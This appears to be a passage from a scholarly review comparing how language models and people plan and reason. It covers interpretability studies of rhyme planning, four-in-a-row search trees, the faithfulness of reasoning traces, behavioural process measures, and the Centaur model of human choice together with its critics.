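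Activations are hard to interpret one by one, because each usually takes part in many unrelated calculations. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate part of Claude's computation using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. They worked out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. The experiment then went as follows:

1. They traced the word "rabbit" back to the features that had contributed to it. Some of the important ones were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for its rhyme, and these had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".
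2. They suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break in Claude itself. "Habit" became a much more likely ending.
3. They suppressed both candidates and added a "green" feature found in another poem. This made "green" a likely ending, although it doesn't rhyme. The change had an effect only at the line break, and not at any other token they tried.
4. They looked at the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features had also promoted features for comparisons, which led Claude to write "like". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, quote the line Claude wrote when "rabbit" was suppressed: "His hunger was a powerful habit". The comparison had gone.

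The second and third steps are evidence of forward planning, and the fourth is evidence of backward planning.

Lindsey and colleagues also added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. In one poem, which opened with a line about moonlight, Claude had originally followed with a line about a peaceful night. It wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with "green" added and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" with "rabbit" added, changing the earlier words in each line to fit the new ending.

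This is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a line, because a change at one token, before the line began, produced a different line that still made sense. It is less clear how often the model plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. Adding a feature shows that it can control a line, but not that such features normally do. Suppressing a feature that was already active is better evidence that they normally do, but the detailed results of this kind cover only a few examples.

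### The accountant

Hanna and Ameisen tested a much shorter plan. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a writer has to choose "a" or "an" before writing the noun that determines which is right. A model that writes "an" because "accountant" will be the next word meets both conditions.

The study used five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and descriptions of 458 professions and objects. The two smallest models always wrote "a", which was right 77 per cent of the time because 353 of the descriptions needed it. All five models chose "a" correctly in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, but only the largest did as well with "an". On "an", the models with 4 and 8 billion weights fell between the largest and the two smallest.

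In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that promote "an". When the researchers switched off the features for the upcoming noun, the models chose "an" less often. When the researchers made these features five times as strong in cases a model had got wrong, it chose "an" much more often. Strengthening the features also worked in the two middle-sized models, so these models seem to have the same mechanism in a weaker form. Neither change had much effect when the noun needed "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

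Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, as a word that often appears nearby, by strengthening them while holding all the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the other features could change, so most of it must pass through the intermediate features for choosing an article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible for a similar task in which five dogs are present, four leave, and the model has to write "there is 1". Smaller models could work out that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

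Maar and colleagues found a related effect in all 23 open-weight models they tested, including some with only a billion weights. When they shifted a model's activations at the end of a question towards an answer such as "heart" and away from "eye", it wrote "a" more often and "an" less often. This is compatible with the failures of the smallest Qwen models, because a representation of the coming noun can influence the choice of article without being strong enough to make it correct.

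### Looking for the rabbit in other models

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers have looked for planned rhymes in open-weight models. Maar and colleagues used a simpler method than Anthropic's. To switch a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for example, they took the difference between a model's average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick" and lines that rhyme with "pain", much as Lepori and colleagues did with possible and impossible events. They then added 1.5 times that difference to the activations at a single token at the end of the first line. In nearly all the models, the second line then had the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes.

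Maar and colleagues tested whether the rest of a line prepares for its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what was left. In one case, the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick", and was then given only "And stood for years, enduring every". If the line leads up to its rhyme, the model should choose a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, even without seeing "brick". All the models did, and the researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

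That conclusion is too strong if it means that the models choose a rhyme before they start the line. The change worked in every model at the last word of the first line, where the model reads "brick". A model that improvised would also have to look back at that word to find a rhyme, so changing the word's representation would change the rhyme whether or not the model had a plan. The deleted-word test has a similar limit, because a model could choose its rhyme only a few words before the end, such as after "in the", when "night" is already a likely ending.

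A change at the line break is more informative, because the line break doesn't contain the rhyming word. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there in only two kinds of model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights and Gemma 3 with 27 billion.

Ma and Rui (2026) examined this difference in *Where's the Plan?*. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". While a model continued the "fright" line, they replaced its activations at the line break with those from the "fear" line. If the model relied on its activations at the line break to choose a rhyme, it should rhyme with "fear" instead. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 switched rhymes up to 63 per cent of the time, but 13 other models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, almost never did. The 63 per cent is uncertain because the test used only five pairs of lines (the 95 per cent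 interval runs from 48 to 78), but the contrast with the other models is clear.

Probes could nevertheless predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest model of each family. In most of these models, that information had almost no influence on the rhyme, so a successful probe does not by itself show that a model uses the information it detects.

In the Gemma model, five attention heads accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect. Attention heads carry information from one token to another in a transformer, and these five carried the rhyme from the last word to the line break. The model could store the rhyme's sound there without having chosen a word, and Ma and Rui did not test whether it wrote the rest of the line to lead up to the rhyme.

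Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen models plan a line of verse around its rhyme. They altered features for the rhyme sound at the end of a couplet's first line, which made the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. They then removed the last word from each new second line and from the original second line, and asked the model to end both with the new rhyme. If the model had planned the new line around that rhyme, the line should have been easier to finish, but the model did about equally well on both. It appeared to start the second line with little planning and to retrieve the rhyme from the first line only as the second was ending. In a few couplets, the larger models planned a short phrase, such as "in the night".

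Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's carrot line to a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights. The model wrote, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that both represented "habit" in advance and influenced the words before it. Some features responded to the sounds in "grab it", and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". These features combined to produce "habit" only at the last word.

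The same model that improvised in one task planned in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which has the number 1 in the programming language Python. A feature for "1" was active while the model was still writing the first part of the command. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early, and the program failed its test.

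*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) is the most extensive study that failed to find planned rhymes. It tested four open-weight models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Jacopin added a feature for "around" at the line break before a poem's last line, which was due to rhyme with "about". In 703 of 720 attempts, "around" became the first word of the line, but the rhyme hardly changed. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about." The added feature affected the next word, but its effect had worn off by the end of the line.

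### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Where a change altered the rhyme | Did the line prepare for the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Yes, in the examples examined |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) | Only just before the rhyme | No |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open-weight models | Last word of the first line; in a few models, also the line break | More often than chance |
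| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 (up to 14 billion) | End of the first line, in larger models | Little sign of it |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open-weight models | Last word of the first line; in one model, also the line break | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Four small open-weight models | Only just before the rhyme | No plan found |

Size explains part of the pattern. Larger Qwen models were better at choosing articles, Maar and colleagues' measures of planning generally rose with size, and the clearest negative results come from models with under 3 billion weights. But size can't explain all of it, because the Llama model with 70 billion weights did not use the line break, while the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion did.

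Training may matter too. Models trained to follow instructions scored higher on Maar and colleagues' measures than versions without that training. Hanna and Ameisen point out that ordinary training on text puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant" next. A model trained on its own writing has to continue from its own mistakes. Nobody has yet tested whether this explains the higher scores.

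The tools are another possible explanation. Anthropic traced features back from a finished rhyme, but Jacopin could not do this and instead searched for features that promote particular words. This search tends to find features for saying a word now and could miss those for saying it later. The size of the effect also depends heavily on which feature is chosen. In one model, replacing a single added feature with another raised the largest effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the word's starting probability, though the word remained unlikely.

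To avoid this problem, Jacopin ran a further test that used no features, on pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. Jacopin replaced all of a Gemma 2 model's activations at the line break with those from the other poem. The model then produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. A missing feature cannot explain that result, which agrees with what Ma and Rui found in most of their models. But Jacopin could run this test on only one model, and even without the replacement, that model kept to the poem's own rhyme in fewer than a third of its lines. A negative result at the line break also does not rule out a plan that forms halfway through the line.

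Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Suppose a model stores the fact that the first line ended in "-ight", starts the second line without using it, and then writes "in the night". Maar and colleagues would probably count this as planning, since the rhyme came from a representation at the end of the first line and the words "in the" helped lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen would call it forward planning with a short stretch of backward planning at the end. Nainani and colleagues require a feature for the specific word "night", not just its sound, so they would find no plan at the start of the line. All three could agree on what the model did and still disagree about whether it planned. Jacopin, for instance, describes Hanna and Ameisen as having reproduced rhyme planning, but by their own two conditions they mostly found only the first half.

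Good evidence shows that many models keep track of a rhyme and that some prepare for a word they are about to write. So far, only the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku give strong evidence that a model chose possible endings before starting a line and wrote towards one of them. These studies didn't test today's most capable models, so the negative results are weak evidence about what those models do.

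### Two couplets that rhyme

Given the same first line about a carrot, Claude wrote a second line about a starving rabbit, and the small Gemma model wrote one about a crunchy habit. Both lines rhyme and fit the first line reasonably well. Claude had considered its ending in advance, while Gemma apparently found its rhyme at the last word, but readers can't tell this from the lines alone.

A larger set of couplets could provide some evidence. In tests by Maar and colleagues, models that rhymed more reliably also tended to score higher on measures of planning. A model that doesn't choose its rhyme until the end of the line should sometimes reach a point where no rhyming word makes sense. First lines with few possible rhymes would therefore be a better test than lines ending in "-ight", which have many. But a model with a large vocabulary might usually produce a suitable rhyme without planning,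 so even a long run of good couplets would not prove that it had planned them.

Planning a rhyme would not make a model's process human. People plan some of their words before they speak, but these experiments did not include people writing couplets. A poet might choose the rhyme first, find it halfway through the line, or finish the line and then revise the beginning to fit. A model that writes its answer in one pass can do only the first two.

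## How models and people look ahead in a board game

Planning in a board game usually means comparing several moves by considering how the opponent might reply to each. This is more demanding than picking a rhyme before writing a line. Psychologists have measured how people plan this way in a game called four-in-a-row, and language models have since played the same game.

### How far people look ahead

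As Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, psychologists can't observe planning directly, so they usually write a program that plans in a particular way, fit it to people's choices and see how well it predicts them. Most of these programs search a tree of possible moves and replies. A complete tree soon becomes too big to search, because even 30 options at each of four steps give 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences. Experiments suggest that people cope by dropping unpromising branches early, relying on habit for some decisions and limiting how far ahead they look.

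In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues built a simulated player to study how people play the game (*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, 2023). It scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and then extends whichever line of play looks best so far. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as an inattentive person might. After the researchers fitted it to the games of 40 people, it predicted 41 per cent of the moves that the researchers had not used for fitting, far more than chance.

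A program could predict people's moves without choosing them the way people do, so the researchers also compared its search with people's behavior while they chose a move. Its search trees predicted how long people took over a move (an average correlation of 0.35), and the squares it considered resembled those where people looked (0.54, in ten people). These correlations are moderate, but there would be no reason to expect them from a program that chose its moves by an unrelated method.

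Thirty people then played over five sessions. The program's estimate of their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Players gained 90 points on a standard scale of playing strength. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Planning depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

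People seem to plan differently when a game is new to them. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play noughts and crosses and a selection of 40 unfamiliar games of the same type, each only once. The program that best predicted their moves looks one move ahead and favours moves that build the player's own line or block the opponent's. In 37 of the 41 games, it predicted moves better than a program that looks about five moves ahead and one that moves at random. The five-move program also scored positions in a more sophisticated way, so depth may not be the only reason it did worse. Late in a game, when fewer squares were open, programs that looked further ahead predicted people's moves about as well as the one-move program.

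People plan differently depending on how much they have practised, so a language model has no single human way of planning to match. A model that looks one move ahead in four-in-a-row might resemble a beginner but not someone who has practised for a week.

### Using what lookahead finds

Suppose a player is choosing between two moves, A and B. Judged by the board straight after each move, A looks worth 5 to the player and B looks worth 3. But the opponent's best reply to A leaves a position worth −2 to the player, and the best reply to B leaves one worth 2. A player who looks only one move ahead picks A, but one who uses the tree picks B, because a sensible opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player.

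Computer scientists describe this as passing values back up the tree. If h(s) is the score a player gives a position s at a glance, its value V(s) is

- h(s), if the player looks no further;
- the highest V among the next positions, if it is the player's turn;
- the lowest V among the next positions, if it is the opponent's turn.

A player can also give the replies only part of the weight, so that

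V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (the value passed back from the next positions)

where γ runs from 0 for a short-sighted player to 1 for one who relies entirely on the deepest positions considered. In the example, A is worth 5 − 7γ and B is worth 3 − γ. The two are equal when γ is ⅓, so the player picks A below that weight and B above it.

Two players could write down the same tree of possible continuations and still choose different moves. So even if a player's written reasoning lists many replies and counter-replies, those may not have influenced the choice.

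### What the models wrote and what they played

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, by Sixing Chen and colleagues, tests whether language models use the search trees they write in their reasoning traces. The researchers ran a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 models, with four games for every pair. They counted the same model at two effort settings as two models. The developers of 13 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, provide only summaries of the reasoning traces, so the analysis covers the other 14, nearly all of them open-weight.

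GPT-5 turned each of the models' 9,696 traces into a tree of the moves explicitly considered in it. A person also made trees from 140 of these traces. The two trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6 per cent of cases and were identical in 75 per cent. Most mismatches were small, so GPT-5's trees seem to be a good record of what the models wrote.

The trees were shallow, with a maximum depth that averaged 1.78 moves across models, counting each player's move separately. Individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. In the 140 trees made by hand, the models considered 800 possible first moves but only 186 replies to them. By comparison, van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people look four to six moves ahead.

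Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, also won more often at high effort than at medium effort, with the same weights. Breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, predicted its win rate, and adding depth to breadth did not improve the prediction. This is weak evidence that depth doesn't matter, because there were only 14 data points and models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply.

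The researchers then tried to predict each model's choice from its tree. One rule passed values back from the deepest moves, and a second scored only the positions immediately after the model's own possible moves. The second rule fitted better for all 13 models with enough data. It alone was right on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for the first rule alone. When the researchers let γ vary, the best value was close to zero for every model. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a program needed tree search to predict people's choices well.

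The method of scoring positions came from research on people, and it might have made deep moves look useless. When the researchers replaced it with more general pattern counts, the short-sighted rule still fitted better for every model. The best γ was again zero for ten models, but it was 0.21 and 0.23 for two others, and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. A player with a γ of 0.44 would pick B in the earlier example, so this model may have made some use of the replies it wrote.

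The short-sighted rule counts the opponent's patterns as well as the player's own, and models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often. Someone who notices three enemy pieces in a row can tell that the fourth square matters without imagining the next move.

The full-tree rule may also have been at an unfair disadvantage. The models wrote no opponent reply for most of their possible moves, so the rule had to compare moves scored after the opponent's best reply with moves scored before any reply. This could make the moves a model had examined more closely look worse. If models mostly examine moves they already favour, the rule would predict that they avoid those moves. Simulations of players following each rule showed that the method could tell the two rules apart for 12 of the 13 models, but a model might use replies in a third way, such as checking its favourite move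 for a disastrous reply.

### Deleting parts of a trace

The researchers also tested directly whether the traces affected the moves. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph in three models' traces by its role and the moves discussed in it. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave the edited trace back to the model that had written it, and asked for a move without allowing further reasoning. They always deleted the statement of the final decision so that the model could not simply repeat it.

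| Also deleted, besides the final decision | How often the move changed (three models) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 2.1% |
| All discussion of the largest rejected branch | 1.2%, 0%, 0.4% |
| All discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, except paragraphs that considered only the model's own first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that considered only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

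Removing the discussion of the chosen move from a trace often changed the model's choice, while removing the discussion of a rejected move almost never did. This is good evidence that the traces affected the moves. But even without the discussion of the chosen move, the models still chose it in 40 to 68 per cent of cases, depending on the model, perhaps because the board or the rest of the trace gave them enough information.

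Restoring only the shallowest paragraphs brought back the original move in nearly every case, and also restoring the opponent's replies made little further difference. The researchers conclude that looking further ahead has a negligible causal effect on the choice. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the model did not need to reread its deeper analysis when it answered. Suppose a model works through three moves of replies and then writes, "So the centre square is best." The researchers would restore that sentence with the shallow paragraphs because it names only a first move, even if the deeper analysis had led the model to write it. A test that stopped the model from writing deeper moves in the first place would show whether they affect the choice.

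### How different from people?

The gap between 1.78 moves for the models and four to six for people is less certain than it looks, because researchers read the models' depth from text but inferred people's depth from their choices. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that players report looking less far ahead than their program estimates, that the program plans later moves only loosely, and that its estimates fall if it stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change. A language model, meanwhile, may consider replies in its activations without writing them down. Sixing Chen and colleagues acknowledge the difference in method, but they could have reduced it by fitting the simulated human player to the models' moves alone, which would have given the same kind of estimate for both.

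Studies measure "depth" differently, and *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* points out that it has no unique definition. Its experiment used a puzzle about collecting gems along a path, and measured depth as the number of gems a person planned to collect. In four-in-a-row, the human figure is the length of the best line of play in the program's tree, and the models' figure is the length of the longest line, good or bad. This difference can't explain the gap between the two figures, because the longest line in a tree is always at least as long as the best one.

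If the models did ignore their deeper moves, that may have been sensible. A model that misplaces a piece when it imagines the board two moves later could wrongly conclude that A is worth −2. The more often a model makes such mistakes, the less weight it should give to its deeper moves. Sixing Chen and colleagues suggest this explanation among others. Models may also have learned to respond to obvious threats instead of comparing whole lines of play, or transformers may be bad at passing values back through a tree spread over a long text.

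None of these explains why a model would write deeper moves that it doesn't use. The researchers suggest that people stop looking ahead when further thought isn't worth the effort, while models are under too little pressure to leave out useless steps.

This evidence comes from one game and from models released mostly in 2025. Newer models can solve sliding puzzles that those models could not, so they may also look further ahead in four-in-a-row or make better use of what they find.

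### What reasoning traces can reveal

A reasoning trace is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that leads to the answer. The four-in-a-row traces may be unfaithful because they include analysis that had little influence on the answer. A trace can also mislead by presenting a question as open when the model could already give its final answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1, which also played in the tournament. As each model worked on multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a probe to predict its final answer from its activations. They also cut the trace short and asked the model to answer immediately. Another language model, which saw only the text so far, judged whether the trace had reached a final answer.

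On fairly easy questions from a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the early answers often matched the final answer from the start, long before a reader could tell it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved more gradually. The researchers measured how much the probe's rate of improvement differed from the text reader's, with 0 meaning no difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.42 on the easier questions and 0.01 on the harder ones, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.44 and 0.23. A trace therefore seems to be better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model needs the trace to find it, at least for R1.

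Some expressions of doubt were genuine. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. But the researchers got inconsistent results when they checked whether these expressions and the shifts happened at the same point in the trace.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, asked three smaller models for an answer after each sentence of their reasoning traces. They left out traces where the model was right without any reasoning. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and stayed high afterwards. On average, the jump came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the trace for Gemma 4 and 43 to 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the set of problems. The models often went on to express doubts and recheck their work.

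The researchers then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before the jump and removed everything after it, the model kept its answer 61 per cent of the time. When they left the first part intact and changed 20 per cent of the numbers after the jump, it kept its answer 95 per cent of the time. The early steps therefore affected the answer, which they would not do if the model had written the trace merely to justify an answer it already had.

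Scalena and colleagues call the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have little or no effect on the answer, but this is too strong for steps that check it. A person who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has not changed the answer, but the second addition could have caught a mistake. If a check had changed the model's answer, the jump to its final answer would normally have come later, so the method tends to find checks that confirmed the answer the model already had. When the researchers altered half of the numbers after the jump, the answer changed 28 per cent of the time, so the model was still using some of that text.

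A fairer comparison with people might use their spoken reasoning. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recorded 640 people thinking aloud as they played the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, and used language-processing tools to turn their speech into graphs of their reasoning. A similar study of four-in-a-row could compare trees from people's speech with trees from models' traces.

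In 1946 the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to describe their thinking as they chose a move, and found no difference between stronger and weaker players. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that some later studies found that experts search differently from novices. If those studies are right, search trees based on what players say could miss a real difference in how people plan.

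## Measuring whether a process is human-like

People and models can both leave things out when they describe their own reasoning, so psychologists also use process measures. These are features of behaviour, such as timing, order of steps or type of error, that indicate how someone reached an answer. They were developed by psychologists to decide between theories of the human mind, and researchers now use them to compare people with language models.

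### Reading a process from behaviour

Response times can show where people choose to spend effort. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane et al., 2025) examined over 12 million online games. Players thought longer in positions where further thought was more useful, and stronger players showed this pattern more clearly. Someone who spent ten seconds on every move might play just as well without showing this pattern.

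A wrong answer can reveal that the solver took a shortcut. Suppose a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave is half full after 59 days, but it is tempting to halve 60 and answer 30. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) distinguished tempting wrong answers like this from other wrong answers. Early and small models mostly gave the other kind, such as "a lot". Both errors would get the same score on an exam, but only "30 days" suggests that the solver followed the problem.

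The same pattern of errors can have different causes. In the Wason task, people see four cards and a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and choose which cards to turn over to check it. They do better when the rule is realistic, such as one about who may drink alcohol. According to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), several models did too. People might find realistic rules easier because they have enforced them, while models might find them easier because they have read about them.

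Psychologists can also record the order of steps. In some planning tasks, people have to move the mouse over each option to see what it is worth, so their mouse movements show what they considered before they chose.

Reactions to feedback are another kind of evidence. Suppose a person and a program each choose six times between two decks of cards:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
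| Person | A, win | A, win | A, loss | B, loss | A, win | A, win |
| Program | A, win | B, win | A, loss | B, loss | A, win | B, win |

The person and the program both win four times. The person stays with a deck after a win and switches after a loss, while the program alternates between decks whatever the result. Since both switch after every loss, telling them apart requires looking at what they do after a win.

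Process measures are still measures of behaviour, so Guest and Martin's objection applies to them too. But a mismatch between the model and people on these measures can rule out explanations that the answers alone cannot.

### Same scores, different behaviour

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three models from 2025. Each model completed the set 50 times. On 13 of the tasks, the models' scores did not differ significantly from people's.

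For each task, the researchers trained a classifier to tell people from models. They measured its success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is

AUC = P(a random human run looks more human to the classifier than a random model run)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the 13 tasks with matching scores, the classifier averaged an AUC of 0.55 when given only the scores and 0.88 when given the process measures. One example was the familiar puzzle of clicking every square that shows an object such as a bus. People and models did equally well but clicked the squares in different orders.

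The models clearly behaved differently from people, but not necessarily because they thought differently. They received a screenshot and replied with a command, such as a pair of coordinates, which other software turned into a mouse click. Some measures, such as click precision and cursor smoothness, therefore partly reflect that software. The instructions sometimes differed too. In one task, people read that they would lose points for each tile they uncovered, but the models' printed prompt does not mention a penalty.

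The 150 runs also came from only three models. If three people had each done the tasks 50 times, a classifier could probably learn their habits and distinguish their runs from those of 97 other people, but this would not show that the three had inhuman minds. Testing the classifier on models it had not seen in training would be more informative, as would including some people who repeated the tasks many times.

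Three of the four researchers work for a company called Proof of Human, and they present process measures as a way to detect automated programs online. For that purpose, it does not matter whether a difference between humans and programs comes from their reasoning or from how they click. Training models on human behaviour narrowed the gap between models and humans on the training tasks, but the improvement mostly did not carry over to other tasks.

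### Hard problems take longer

There is also evidence that models produce longer reasoning traces on problems that take people longer (de Varda et al., *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, 2025). *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the figures for the published study, which compared people with DeepSeek-R1 on seven tasks. The correlation between trace length and human time averaged 0.57 across problems within a task and was 0.97 across tasks. Within a task, trace length therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in how long people take.

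Not every model that writes long traces shows this similarity. Hu and Wang cite research on smaller models trained to imitate larger models' traces. The smaller models kept the style, but their average correlation with people's response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the larger models.

Difficulty with the same problems does not show that a language model and a person use the same procedure. For example, repeated addition and column multiplication both take longer when the numbers have more digits, so their times would be correlated on a mixed set of problems.

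The psychologist Marin Dujmović made a similar objection, comparing people and models to birds and cars. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues replied that the similarity is real and needs explaining, but is "rational" rather than algorithmic. In other words, people and models both spend more effort where a sensible solver would. That claim is reasonable, but weaker than saying that they solve the problems in the same way.

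Ivan Vankov and colleagues objected that trace length may just be a learned habit. When they changed the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, its accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks, and it wrote long traces even for problems like 2 + 2. Hu and Wang then changed this setting in two GPT-OSS models, and the correlation between trace length and people's response times stayed almost the same. They conclude that training determines how a model divides its effort between problems.

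Their test is weaker than it looks. The setting barely changed the length of the arithmetic traces, so there was little reason to expect a different correlation. They also used the logarithm of the number of tokens C. If a higher setting had doubled the length of every trace, then

log(2C) = log 2 + log C

Every value would have risen by the same amount, leaving the correlation unchanged.

The results on types of sum are more informative. People took longer over sums that involve carrying when the numbers were in digits, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote longer traces for them. Carrying is a step in the method taught at school, so the longer traces hint at the procedure the model used as well as the difficulty of the sums. But a model that added in some other way and then wrote out the school method would also produce a longer trace when there was a digit to carry.

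Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem and found a difference that these correlations do not show. People spent less time on the attempts they got wrong, while models wrote more tokens on theirs. So although the same problems are hard for both, a person may give up and guess while a model keeps going. Incentives might explain part of this, since a paid participant gains by finishing early and a model usually does not.

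### A model trained on ten million choices

Some researchers have tried to make a model behave like people in general. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, covering about 60,000 people and 10.7 million choices. A typical passage describes what a participant saw, which key they pressed and how many points they won. The researchers then created a model called Centaur by adding a small set of weights to Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and training them to predict the participants' responses.

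They tested it on people whose data they had left out of the training. Their measure was the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower values are better:

| | Average of −log p | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' specialised models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama, before the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

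Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Llama did almost as well as they did without any training on the experiments.

Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. It had been trained on a task about spaceships that travel to other planets for treasure, and it predicted people's choices when the story was changed to magic carpets. It also predicted choices in a type of gambling task with three options, after training only on versions with two options or more than three. It predicted people's answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although the researchers had kept logic problems out of its training data.

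The researchers then let Centaur make its own choices in a task that involved exploring unfamiliar options. It scored 54.1 on average, close to people's 52.8. In economic games, it correctly predicted 64 per cent of people's responses but only 35 per cent of an artificial player's, so it had learned something more specific than how to predict any player.

People tended to respond more slowly when Centaur was less certain what they would choose, and its uncertainty predicted their response times better than Llama's or the specialised models' did. Centaur's activations also predicted brain activity better than Llama's while people performed the task with magic carpets or an abstract version of it.

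Binz and colleagues say that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and write that the next step is to turn it into one.

They give an example of how it might help. People had to choose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1 generated a possible rule, in which people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. Centaur predicted the choices better than this rule. When only Centaur was right, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers wrote a new rule that weighs both considerations, and it predicted choices about as well as Centaur. Unlike Centaur, the new rule is a hypothesis about how people choose, which other experiments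 can test.

### What Centaur's critics found

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs to understand the experiments to predict the choices. They took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and altered its input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of what happened on each turn.
- They removed everything except the list of choices.
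- They replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, whatever the rest of the text might say.

(Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the order as "Please choose option A", but the paper has J.)

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it was given only the list of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns in the data.

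The order to choose J is weak evidence for this. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant would do, and the text after the order described someone who often chose other options. A person predicting that participant's next choice would reasonably expect more disobedience.

The lists of choices are better evidence. Someone who repeats their last choice 80 per cent of the time is easy to predict without knowing what the choices are about. If such patterns are enough to beat the specialised models on some tasks, beating those models does not show that Centaur has learned how people do the tasks. Centaur may still have learned more than these patterns, because its predictions were significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions. Liu and Ding acknowledge this, but suggest that the original text may have helped partly because it resembled the training data.

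Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, make a more general objection. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A theory of the mind has to rule out some kinds of behaviour.
2. A system like Centaur could learn to reproduce almost any regular behaviour, including behaviour that no person shows.
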